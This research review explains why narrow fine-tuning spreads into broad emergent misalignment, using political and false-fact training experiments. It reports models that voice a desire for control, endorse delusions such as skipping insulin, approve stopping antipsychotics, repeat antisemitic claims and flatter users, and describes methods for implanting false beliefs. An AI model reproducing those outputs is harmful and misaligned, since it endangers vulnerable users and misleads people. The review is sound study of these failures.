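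Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns during pretraining to write in the voices of many kinds of characters, because stories, forums and interviews are full of them. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the character of someone who gives bad advice, because writing as that character makes such advice more likely. The character also has typical things to say about crime, money and power, so these become more likely too.

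When researchers rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for writing insecure code or giving bad advice, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT." Before this training, its reasoning more often referred to its role as ChatGPT.

The wider misbehavior does not seem to have a single cause. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features did. If political training works similarly, a model could become more extreme without becoming less truthful, or the reverse.

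Persona vectors, which other researchers introduced in 2025, are a simpler way to find and adjust a character trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts with a description of the trait in ordinary words. Researchers collect one group of answers that show the trait and another that do not, then subtract the average activations:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

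Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one suppresses it. Researchers can also use the vector to monitor whether the trait is becoming stronger. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting persona vectors changed the level of emergent misalignment, both during and after training. Researchers have to name a trait before they can find its vector, while the autoencoder can find traits that nobody had thought of.

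### How strong is the evidence for personas?

If personas come from pretraining, the effect should not depend on the later training that turns a model into a polite assistant. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had only been pretrained, and it also became misaligned. But they had to put their questions inside a programming task to get usable answers, which made it harder to distinguish emergent misalignment from the insecure code the model had learned to write.

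*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. That model was less misaligned at first, but all four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. After the financial training, the model with the extra text recommended "absolute censorship" to limit cultural and political diversity. This is consistent with the persona explanation, since adding good characters to the pretraining data does not remove the bad ones. But it suggests that a developer can't rely on a well-behaved starting model to contain the effects of later training.

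Models trained on different subjects also seem to change in similar ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* used 50 pairs of harmful and harmless answers to measure whether fine-tuning had made the harmful answer more likely relative to the harmless one. It had in at least 49 pairs for each of the medical, finance and sports models. The finance and sports results are more informative than the medical result, which is unsurprising because the medical model wrote the harmful answers and the researchers selected the pairs from its output.

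Other researchers are less convinced. The *Nature* referee who objected to the teaching interpretation also wrote that misaligned answers were too rare to show that models learn misaligned personas. That criticism applied to Betley and colleagues' experiments, which did not examine features inside the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) considered internal evidence and found only limited support for stable signs of emergent misalignment.

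The same study found that superficial properties of the training data had large effects. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign its misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely because the answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Some apparent changes in a model's character may therefore come from the format of the data. For political experiments, it would be sensible to check that the left-leaning and right-leaning answers are similar in length and style.

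### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

Personas explain how training a model on bad car advice could lead it to suggest robbing a bank, but not why the model fails to learn a narrower lesson. Giving bad advice about cars and behaving normally otherwise would fit the training examples just as well.

According to Graham and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that a broad change to the model's persona is an easier solution for the model than a narrow one.

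Suppose a model is fine-tuned to give right-leaning answers to economics questions. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights in many small steps, each of which makes the example answers a little more likely. If the model already has an internal pattern that makes conservative arguments more likely on any subject, strengthening that pattern makes all the example answers more likely at once. To change only its economics answers, the model would also need a way to detect economics questions and leave the pattern unchanged on other subjects. But every training example is about economics, so this extra step never improves the model's performance in training, and the training process doesn't favor it.

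Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments are consistent with this explanation. Most studies of emergent misalignment train a model on thousands of written answers, which could carry subtle traces of the malicious model that wrote them. In these experiments, o3-mini wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. The researchers conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify," perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

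The change to the weights can also be very small. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. An adapter is a small set of added weights, and rank 1 is its simplest form. This shows that a simple change to the weights can affect behavior broadly, but it doesn't show that changing behavior narrowly requires a complicated one.

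Betley and colleagues tested Qwen models every ten steps during training on secure or insecure code. The two groups differed in the security of their code before they began to differ in misalignment, at around step 40. Even if the broad change is easier, then, the model does not necessarily learn it first. The result also means that stopping training early is not a simple way to keep the intended behavior and avoid the misalignment.

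### Neurons that affect every political topic

Zhang and colleagues studied political training directly. They propose that a model may use some of the same internal parts for its views on taxes, guns and immigration, so training on any one of these subjects alters the others. This explanation does not require the model to adopt a character.

They trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model on each of the six topics in IdeoINST. Both copies then processed the same text, and the researchers compared the activations of individual neurons, which here means units in the model's feed-forward layers. A neuron's score on a topic was

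score = √(average of (activation in right copy − activation in left copy)²).

The researchers selected the highest-scoring neurons on each topic, using a threshold of 5 percent. They called a neuron "general" if it passed the threshold on all six topics and "topic-specific" if it passed on only some. General neurons made up about 4.35 percent of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65 percent.

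These figures add up to the 5 percent that the researchers chose as their threshold, so they don't measure how much of a model is political. The overlap is more informative, since about 87 percent of the selected neurons were common to all six topics, and six unrelated selections would have shared almost none. The label "topic-specific" is somewhat misleading because it also covers neurons selected for five of the six topics.

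The overlap may exist only because the score ignores how much a neuron's activation normally varies. A neuron whose activation varies widely on any text could score highly on every political topic even if it has little to do with politics. Repeating the procedure with two copies, one trained to write formally and the other informally, would show how many of the same neurons turn up.

To test whether the neurons affect political answers, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching. They gave a question to a right-leaning copy of the model and recorded the activations of the chosen neurons. Then they gave the same question to the starting model, which generally leaned left, and replaced only those neurons' activations with the recorded values as it wrote its answer. If the answer moved to the right, the neurons had helped cause the shift.

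Patching the general neurons moved the starting model to the right across all six topics. Patching the topic-specific neurons moved it mainly on the matching topic and only slightly on the others. The researchers report the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models and on two political questionnaires not used for training. Keeping the general neurons fixed during fine-tuning also reduced the spread, so a remedy might target them.

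The patching results are good evidence that these neurons can transfer a political shift from one model to another, but weaker evidence for a clean division between general and topic-specific neurons. The general group was almost seven times as large, so replacing its activations would probably have had broader effects anyway. Patching a random group of the same size would help rule this out. The researchers transferred activations only from right-leaning copies, so the test does not show whether the same neurons would move a model to the left. The researchers also instructed the model to take a side, as Chen and colleagues did, so its answers to ordinary prompts might change less.

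### A toy calculation

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why adding more examples on the same topic may not make the result any narrower. In this example, a learner tries to infer which of two kinds of chatbot wrote its training answers. One is a partisan persona that leans right on everything, and the other leans right only on economics and is balanced on other subjects.

Before training, the learner considers the partisan persona 100 times as likely, because its pretraining text contained many consistent partisans and few writers of the other kind. Each new answer changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

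new odds = old odds × (probability of the answer under the persona ÷ probability under economics only).

A right-leaning answer about taxes is equally likely under both possibilities, so the fraction is 1 and the odds remain 100 to 1. They would still be 100 to 1 after 200 or 20,000 such answers.

Training could also include balanced answers about another topic, such as prisons. If each of these answers has a probability of 0.5 under the partisan persona and 0.95 under the economics-only explanation, each one divides the odds in favor of the persona by 1.9.

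| Balanced answers on another topic | Odds, partisan persona to economics only |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 to 1 |
| 4 | 7.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 8 | 1 to 1.7 |
| 12 | 1 to 22 |

Eight balanced answers are enough to reverse the odds, because 1.9⁸ is about 170. If the partisan persona gave balanced answers 90 percent of the time, reversing the odds would take 86. Balanced answers are therefore most useful on subjects where a partisan would rarely give them.

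The calculation is a simplification, because a real model does not consider two hypotheses or calculate odds, and training answers are not independent pieces of evidence. It also implies that training on a soup recipe should make no difference, since both kinds of chatbot would give the same one. That agrees with the earlier finding that 52,000 general examples did not cancel out 1,000 slanted ones. But Graham and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary assistant answers reduced the spread somewhat, which the calculation does not predict.

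The same arithmetic is one way to understand the insecure-code control. A malicious assistant is much more likely than a helpful one to put flaws in code without being asked, so such examples raise the odds that the assistant is malicious. When a teacher has requested the flaws, both assistants would supply them, so those examples hardly change the odds.

### Which explanation fits political training?

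The persona explanation fits the published political results best, and the persona extends beyond the training topic likely because a broad persona is easier to learn than one limited to that topic. The most relevant evidence comes from training data that suggests a character without stating a policy position, such as the answers about country music. The tone of the economics answers also affected the results, which it should not have done if only their political content mattered.

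The models' views also did not always shift together to the left or right. The classical-music model was one exception, and another was a model trained on false claims about food safety, which accepted challenges to mainstream opinion from both the left and the right. A contrarian or an old-fashioned professor might hold such combinations of views, but they are hard to explain if training only moves a model left or right.

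The neurons that Zhang and colleagues identified could still be part of the explanation, because a persona has to be stored somewhere in the model, and neurons that affect several political topics are a plausible place for some of it. They also had the advantage of measuring the internals of politically trained models, while Graham and colleagues inferred personas from what their models wrote. Some of the spread, such as the economics models' slight preferences between literal left and right, probably has little to do with character.

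Researchers have not compared the explanations directly, even outside politics. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), they have supported each one with different data, models and training methods, so it is still unclear why narrow training spreads.

No published study appears to have found a persona feature or vector in a politically fine-tuned model and then suppressed it to see whether the spillover disappears. Graham and colleagues leave this to future work. Researchers could build a vector for conservative opinion from answers on many subjects, fine-tune a model on right-leaning economics, and subtract the vector as the model answers new questions. If its answers on criminal justice returned to their original position while its economics stayed on the right, a persona probably caused the spread, and an owner could hope to remove it. If the economics answers moved back too,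 the model would be using the same internal pattern for the intended change and the spillover, and separating them would be much harder.

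## Is pushing a model left as risky as pushing it right, or toward balance?

If narrow training changes a model's wider behavior because a broad persona is easier to learn, then training toward a progressive persona should have this effect as readily as training toward a conservative one. Whether it does is a separate question from whether training toward balance has the same effect. The two are easy to confuse because a model that starts on the left has to move right to reach the middle.

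### Matched training in both directions

The economics experiment on GPT-4.1 is the cleanest comparison, because the left-leaning and right-leaning training sets answered the same 200 questions. Graham and colleagues found that, averaged over the ten political categories outside economics, left-leaning training moved the model 0.17 to the left on a scale from 0 to 1, and right-leaning training moved it 0.19 to the right. The difference is too small to mean much, and it nearly disappeared when they measured the same models again.

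The spread to other topics was also similar in both directions relative to the intended change. The average shift on other topics was between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the shift on new economics questions, and neither direction was consistently higher.

The everyday business data also gave nearly equal results, with shifts of 0.13 to the left and 0.14 to the right. Workplace advice emphasizing diversity moved GPT-4.1 left by 0.15, about 90 percent of the effect of left-leaning economics, with a quarter as many training answers. In one of these answers, the chatbot warns a manager that a full-time return to the office would burden caregivers and disabled employees. The researchers wrote no right-leaning counterpart, such as advice centered on individual merit, so it is unknown whether the effect of such advice would spread more or less.

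Other pairs of datasets were less even. The first two rows below give the published averages, and the other three are averages of the published results for each category.

| Training data for GPT-4.1 | Right-leaning version moved right by | Left-leaning version moved left by |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Business and finance | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Economics, chatbot tone | 0.13 | 0.16 |
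| Country music; pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Classical music; popular music | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Training on country music had a larger effect than training on pop, but the classical-music answers barely moved the model to the right, probably because a snobbish classical listener is not reliably conservative. The persona seems to matter more than its political side. The two halves of a pair may also differ in strength, as nobody checked whether the country fan's answers are as far to the right as the pop fan's are to the left.

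### How much room the model has to move

Chen and colleagues' results look much less symmetrical. After training on immigration, GPT-3.5 moved 1.40 to the right on the economy but only 0.19 to the left. Most of this difference comes from the model's starting point of −0.78, from which it could move only 0.22 to the left but 1.78 to the right.

One way to correct for this is to divide each shift by the largest shift that was possible in that direction:

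share of available room = size of shift ÷ distance from the starting score to that end of the scale.

The table applies this to Chen and colleagues' published figures for two topics. Each shift is an average over the five versions of the model that they trained on the other topics.

| Model and topic | Starting score | Shift left | Share of room | Shift right | Share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
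| GPT-3.5, economy | −0.78 | 0.19 | 84% | 1.55 | 87% |
| GPT-3.5, guns | −0.11 | 0.72 | 81% | 0.91 | 82% |
| Llama-2-7B, economy | −0.66 | 0.27 | 80% | 1.03 | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B, guns | −0.06 | 0.62 | 66% | 0.30 | 28% |

For GPT-3.5, the correction removes nearly all of the difference between left and right. For Llama-2-7B, it reverses the ranking on the economy. On guns, where Llama-2-7B started close to neutral, left-leaning training moved it twice as far as right-leaning training. So the larger rightward shifts don't show that right-leaning training is more powerful, and on Llama-2-7B it was weaker.

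The correction is imperfect, since the last few answers on a topic may be the hardest to change. But it helps explain why GPT-4.1's shifts were so even. The model scored 0.54 on economics before training, close to the middle of the scale, so it had almost equal room to move in either direction.

### Reasons to expect a difference anyway

The proposed mechanism suggests that pushing a model left is as risky as pushing it right. The persona explanation doesn't depend on which side the persona is on, and the toy calculation gives the same odds if "left" and "right" are swapped. This account predicts the matched shifts in GPT-4.1 and the equal shares in GPT-3.5.

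Equal shifts left and right on ordinary topics could carry different risks, because the text a model learned from may associate different kinds of extremism with each side. For example, conservative writing might often appear near race science, and progressive writing near calls for revolution. There is little evidence for this. The country-music model gave extreme answers to open questions far more often than the pop-music model, but those questions were better suited to detecting right-wing extremism. Nobody has measured how often extremist material accompanies ordinary partisan writing in the pretraining data.

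A model may also be harder to push in one direction than the other. GPT-4.1 seemed harder to push right, since right-leaning examples in its prompt hardly affected other topics. Mixing ordinary answers into the training data also weakened the rightward shift more than the leftward one, which Graham and colleagues attribute to the model's existing left lean. Llama-2-7B's weak response to right-leaning answers fits the same pattern.

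Safety training could also cause the resistance, if developers have trained models harder against racist content than against praise of revolution. None of these experiments separates the effect of safety training from that of the model's starting lean. Researchers could test this by repeating the economics training on a model that has only been pretrained, since it may already have a political lean but has had no safety training.

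A model's resistance to moving right wouldn't necessarily make a rightward push safer, because an owner who sees little change may train the model for longer. In the Gemma-3 experiments, doubling the length of right-leaning economics training increased the rightward shift on forced choices from 12 to 18 percentage points.

### What a leaning judge could hide

Comparing how far models shift cancels out a judge's constant political bias, but not a tendency to miss one side's slant more often. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write training answers meant to lean left or right, then classify them. It labeled as neutral between 44 and 64 percent of the right-leaning answers on gender, race and science. It did the same for at most 2 percent of the left-leaning answers on gender and race, and 29 percent of those on science.

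Perhaps GPT-4 wrote milder answers when it imitated conservatives, so the right-leaning models got a weaker push and the comparison was unfair. Or perhaps GPT-4 fails to notice conservative arguments on these subjects, and so also understated how far the trained models moved to the right. A human annotator who read 180 of the answers labeled 83 left, 73 right and 24 neutral. GPT-4's labels for the whole dataset were less even, so its labeling is probably part of the problem.

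Judges can also err in the other direction and exaggerate rightward shifts, as Khetan and Khetan's check suggested.

Using another judge did not change the overall pattern in the 2024 study. With Claude 3 Sonnet scoring the political compass test, GPT-3.5 moved further right than left, and Llama-2-7B moved further left than right. But for two Gemma-3 models, one trained on left-leaning economics and the other on right-leaning economics, which one shifted more depended on how the shift was measured. When a model judge scored the answers, the left-leaning training produced the larger shift. On forced choices, with no judge, the same two models had moved 7 percentage points to the left and 18 to the right.

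### The "balanced" economics answers

Training GPT-4.1 on economics answers written to be balanced moved its score on new economics questions from 0.54 to 0.50, the middle of the scale. The model also moved right in all ten other political categories, by 0.05 on average and by as much as 0.11 on criminal justice. The average shift was about a quarter of the shift from training on partisan economics answers, but all ten shifts were statistically distinguishable from zero.

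If a model already leans one way, training it toward balance can be read as a push the other way. GPT-4.1 started slightly to the left, was trained to give both sides of economic questions, and began doing so on other subjects. Gemma-3's scores from the judge fit this reading well. Across eleven categories, they started between 0.54 and 0.65 and ended between 0.51 and 0.55, without passing the middle. The subjects on which it had leaned furthest left generally moved the most. On Pew's survey questions, the balanced version of GPT-4.1 also gave answers closer to those of both parties than the starting model had, though the shift toward Republicans' answers was larger.

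The other reading is that the training answers were slanted. Graham and colleagues take this view, writing that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications relative to the starting model. Their published example, on what makes a good tax base, begins with economic efficiency and then says fairness has to be weighed against it. A left-leaning reader might object to that order, though an economist might consider it conventional.

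The effect of tone partly supports this second reading. When the researchers rewrote the balanced answers in a chatbot's usual style but kept the content, the average rightward shift fell from 0.05 to about 0.02. With balanced business answers, it was about 0.01. If giving both sides were the whole cause, the rewritten answers should have produced nearly as large a shift as the originals. The change of tone also weakened the effect of the right-leaning training, but by a smaller proportion.

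Balanced training reduced Gemma-3's share of left-leaning forced choices from 39 to 32 percent, moving it further from an even split. This result is even harder to reconcile with a simple pull toward the middle. An even split isn't necessarily neutral, since one side's options may be more appealing, but the result suggests that the training answers conveyed something besides balance, perhaps the outlook of an academic economist.

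A better test would use the same balanced answers to train a model that clearly starts on the right. If the model moved left, the likely cause would be the balance in the answers, and if it moved further right, the likely cause would be their slant. Until then, an owner who orders balanced training data can expect its effects to spread less than those of partisan data, but still to spread somewhat. The model may also give more extreme answers to prompts that encourage them.

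### Training for neutrality on purpose

Training a model on economics answers that happen to be balanced is an indirect way to make it neutral. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B for neutrality directly, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for treating matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, alike in both tone and helpfulness. They then looked for changes outside the training task.

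The training changed more than the rhetoric it targeted. In one test, researchers asked the model to choose between outcomes that affected different groups of people, and calculated from its choices how much it valued each group's lives. Before training, it valued the lives of every nonwhite group well below those of white people. Afterward, it valued all of these groups' lives much more equally. The same happened for political orientations, religions and public figures. The model's preferences among policy proposals also became more centrist.

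Most people would welcome more equal valuations of lives, but the model was not trained to produce them, so they count as spillover by the standard applied to partisan training. A push toward balance can therefore affect a model well beyond the topics and tasks used in training. The study's three tests of wider effects covered the valuation of lives, help with opposing political requests, and policy preferences, but not extremist answers or factual errors.

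Phan and colleagues report that pushing a model toward balance by rewarding only an even tone makes it more likely to hedge and refuse, since an answer with little content can't favor anyone. They countered this by giving unhelpful answers no reward.

Training for balance can also build in a slant. The researchers defined the balanced answer on each subject as the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, both written by a language model. If the left-leaning example is at −0.8 and the right-leaning one is only at +0.4, the midpoint is −0.2, and training rewards the model for leaning left. The researchers acknowledge this risk and checked the examples for it, but did not test examples written by people.

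In a related experiment, *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) adjusted models' politics along a single scale from left through center to right. They scored candidate answers on 89 qualities, including how far each one argued a liberal or a conservative case. To shift the models right, they raised the reward for conservative argument and lowered the reward for liberal argument by the same amount, leaving the other 87 rewards unchanged. They then fine-tuned three open models on the highest-scoring answers. As they increased the shift in rewards, all three models moved from liberal toward conservative answers, including on political topics left out of the training. The change had little effect on how harmful the answers were.

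This is the most encouraging result for an owner who wants to adjust a model's politics without causing misbehavior. The opinions still spread to new topics, as in the earlier experiments, but harmful behavior largely did not follow. Rewarding the other qualities at the same time may have helped. But a general test of harmfulness could miss remarks like those GPT-4.1 made about race and heredity after economics training.

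A model's neutrality may also be superficial. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the internals of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that made it a chatbot. The later version gave neutral answers but kept the internal structure that distinguishes partisan positions. Training had mostly disconnected that structure from what the model wrote. Tam concludes that such a model may be more fragile than its answers suggest. If other models work the same way, later fine-tuning or even routine compression could bring the old political lean back, as rounding brought back the censorship in R1 1776.

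Ceron and colleagues argue that real neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance could extend to defending Nazism. A developer who wants a balanced model therefore has to decide which range of views is acceptable, and that decision is itself political. If the range is too wide, training the model to be balanced could lead it to give extremist answers.

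## Does training a model to dispute expert consensus make it less truthful?

Partisans disagree about facts as well as values, so an owner who dislikes a chatbot's politics may want it to contradict most experts on climate, vaccines or rent control. Training it to do so can make it less truthful, because the model may come to treat a false claim as true, or may assert the claim while still representing it internally as false. Either problem could spread to other subjects.

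### Four kinds of claim

Some of the political views an owner might want a chatbot to express are value judgments, for example that economic freedom matters more than equality. No measurement could prove this wrong, so a model can learn to argue for it without contradicting anything it has learned about the world.

Other claims are empirical, but experts dispute them. Economists disagree about how many jobs a moderate rise in the minimum wage would eliminate, and pretraining text contains arguments from both sides. Training a model to favor one side changes which arguments it emphasizes. The model's most likely error is presenting an open question as settled.

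Some claims that contradict most experts have good evidence behind them. In early 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. Some aerosol scientists disagreed, and their view later prevailed. Training a model to agree with them at the time would have made it more accurate about the virus, but the training would also have contradicted much of the model's earlier training data.

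Finally, an owner might want a chatbot to make false claims. A right-leaning owner might want it to deny that human activity is warming the planet, and a left-leaning one might want it to say that rent control increases the housing supply.

A claim that contradicts expert consensus can be well supported or false, but a test that scores answers against expert opinion would mark both kinds as errors. Grok's July 2025 prompt allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated. In principle, that condition separates the supported claims from the false ones, but the chatbot still has to judge the evidence correctly.

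### The food-safety experiment

Graham and colleagues tested claims about science as well as politics. They wrote 100 questions about food safety and trained three copies of GPT-4.1, each on a different set of answers. The accurate answers explained, for example, that bacteria multiply rapidly between 40 and 140°F. The wellness answers were also accurate but sounded like a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. The false answers included claims that the temperature range is flexible, that people should trust their senses over a thermometer, and that enzymes in raw milk fight bacteria.

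A model judge then scored the models' answers on other subjects from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous, as in wellness culture). The table shows the starting model's score and how much each kind of training changed it.

| Subject | Starting score | Accurate answers | Wellness answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.06 | +0.49 | +0.88 |
| Science in general | 0.06 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.90 |
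| History and archaeology | 0.11 | −0.08 | +0.35 | +0.86 |
| Weather and nature lore | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.42 | +0.87 |
| Hiring and intuition | 0.16 | −0.12 | +0.47 | +0.79 |
| Hobbies, games and practical skills | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The false answers moved the model almost to the end of the scale on history and weather, which have little to do with food. The wellness answers moved it about halfway, even though their content was accurate.

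Answers to the control questions in the last row changed a great deal here, though they hardly changed after economics training. This is a reason for caution, because the scale partly measures tone. An answer about jigsaw puzzles in a mystical voice may count as credulous even if it contains no false statements.

Other tests give clearer evidence about harm. The next table shows how firmly the models pushed back against users' delusions and dangerous plans (1 is the firmest), how often they gave extreme answers to the eight open questions, and how accurately they solved grade-school math problems.

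| Training answers | Pushback | Extreme answers | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.74 | 0% | 94.6% |
| Food safety, accurate | 0.82 | 0% | 94.2% |
| Food safety, wellness tone | 0.58 | 0% | 94.5% |
| Food safety, false | 0.10 | 69% | 78.4% |
| Supplement marketing | 0.59 | 3% | 95.5% |

The model trained on false answers endorsed nearly every delusion. When a user planned to skip insulin because they believed blocked chakras caused type 1 diabetes, it replied that the pancreas "remembers its true ancient function" once the body's energy is clear. The model trained on wellness answers was less dangerous but still too sympathetic. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, it called wanting to take decisive action understandable.

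Training on the false answers about food also led to more extreme answers about people than training on the country-music answers had (69 percent compared with 51). In other tests, the model suggested that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, matched real events, and that the death toll at Tiananmen Square might have been a few dozen.

Only training on the false answers lowered the model's math accuracy, which fell by 16.2 percentage points. Training on the wellness answers did not affect it, so a test of general ability would not have detected the change in how that model treated people in danger.

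The false answers may have done damage partly by disparaging experts. They included remarks that scientists fixate on temperatures and that modern testing misses things, and a model could have learned a general distrust of experts from such remarks. Training on false answers written in dry textbook prose, with no hostility toward scientists, would help separate this effect from the effect of the falsehoods themselves.

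### True claims chosen to sell or persuade

The supplement-marketing model in the table was trained on 50 answers that recommended products such as collagen and fish oil. Research supported every claim, and every dose was within the range tested in studies, but the answers emphasized whatever favored the product and ended by inviting the user to buy it. Training on these answers lowered pushback to 0.59, about as much as training on the wellness answers did. In one test, a user describing grandiose delusions had decided to stop taking antipsychotic drugs, and the model approved of the decision.

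Political talking points are often true but selective in this way. However, the academic economics answers were also one-sided, and the models trained on them pushed back slightly more than the starting model. Selective answers alone therefore don't seem to be enough to stop a model from contradicting users. The marketing answers also taught the model to please a customer, which may explain why it stopped.

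*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related effect after training a model for immediate user satisfaction. The association between the model's claims and the facts it had been given fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Tests of the model's internal estimates suggested that it could still identify the facts but had become less likely to report them.

Persuasion measurably reduces accuracy in politics too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues in three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They then checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims using a language model with web search, whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with professional fact-checkers'.

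The instruction to provide plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive, but it also made the claims less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were rated accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 percent under the others.

The effect of further training depended on its goal. In one method, which left the chatbot's weights unchanged, a separate model predicted which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. This made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning the same models on about 9,000 successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with no reliable gain in persuasion. So training on political arguments doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked only claims made while persuading,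 so the results don't show whether the models became less truthful about anything else.

On ordinary political issues, a large Llama model that the researchers told to use fabricated information made more false claims but persuaded no more people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but they were far less effective at promoting conspiracies when told to give only accurate information. An owner can therefore require a chatbot to be accurate without making it much less persuasive in defending lower taxes, but probably not in defending a false claim.

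### Wrong answers the model still rates as wrong

A second group of experiments used false answers without the wellness rhetoric. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers into five grades, from nearly correct to nonsensical, and trained a separate copy of the model on each grade.

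Training a model on wrong advice can cause emergent misalignment, and here the amount depended on how wrong the answers were. After training on the mildest arithmetic errors, 4 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60 percent after training on the worst. Training on wrong answers in any of the four subjects hardly reduced the model's general knowledge, so training on falsehoods doesn't inevitably cause the loss of mathematical ability seen in the food-safety experiment.

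The researchers also measured what they call the model's belief in an answer. One measure is the probability the model gives it in a multiple-choice question. Another uses a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. The lower the original model's belief in the training answers, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 in all four subjects on one set of test questions. After training, the model wrote wrong answers but still favored the correct ones in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

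They then tried something closer to a political adjustment, changing a single fact at a time. For each of 12 recent events whose outcomes the model already knew, they created two sets of training answers asserting the same false outcome. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the falsehood was true, including its consequences. They removed these instructions before training.

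The coherent story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained on bare assertions, misalignment was higher the more strongly the probe still favored the truth (correlation 0.96).

There are possible explanations other than inconsistency. Nonsensical arithmetic suggests a careless or malicious assistant more strongly than a small slip does, so the persona explanation also predicts that worse errors will cause more misalignment. Answers written under instructions to hide the truth may also carry traces of those instructions, as the number sequences from an "evil" model did in Betley and colleagues' experiment.

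Whichever explanation is right, an owner would have trouble spotting the danger in the training data. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2 percent of any false-fact dataset. Persona vectors detected that the data was false but gave the two versions similar scores, even though one caused more misalignment.

A coherent story isn't a good remedy for an owner who cares about accuracy. It reduces misbehavior on other subjects by making the model more fully accept the falsehood it was trained on.

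### How far one false fact spreads

Making a model accept a false fact takes considerable effort. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, written as if the fact were true. They then fine-tuned the model on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

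Models trained on plausible falsehoods, such as an invented account of a golfer turning down a rival league, usually defended them in debate with another model and when told to reason from first principles. Models abandoned flagrant falsehoods more easily. For example, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

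The implanted facts also affected answers about their consequences. The gravity law, for instance, changed the model's estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. A consistent model should adjust related answers when it learns a new fact, but this allows a false claim about one subject to produce errors in several others. When the training data didn't include the ordinary web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model also tended to mention the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions, much as Grok brought up South Africa in answers about baseball.

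Instructions had a shallower effect. With a persuasive system prompt, the model used the false fact in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this by training models to accept whatever facts appear between special tags in a prompt. The method worked nearly as well as training on documents for each fact on some tests, but fell short on others. A chatbot instructed to deny global warming would therefore probably do so until a user argued with it.

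Slocum and colleagues caution that they implanted isolated facts, not connected systems of belief. Political disputes about facts usually involve such systems. Someone who denies that humans are warming the planet must also explain the temperature records, the climate models and the scientists' agreement.

### Does denying one fact require distrusting many?

One argument against training a model to dispute expert consensus is that it could make the model less truthful on other subjects. A model learns that vaccines are safe from the same journals, agencies and textbooks from which it learns how insulin works. Denying that vaccines are safe implies that those sources are unreliable, so a model trained to do this may also start to deny established facts about insulin.

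The food-safety results fit this argument well, including the answer about insulin. But consensus is sometimes wrong, and correcting it doesn't require distrusting science in general. The scientists who argued that COVID-19 was airborne relied on measurements and physics that their opponents also accepted. The argument is therefore strongest when a model is trained to deny consensus without evidence. Training data for a minority claim could include the evidence and explain where most experts went wrong. The results for coherent stories suggest that this might reduce misalignment. But those stories were false, so the benefit must have come from their coherence, which a conspiracy theory can also have.

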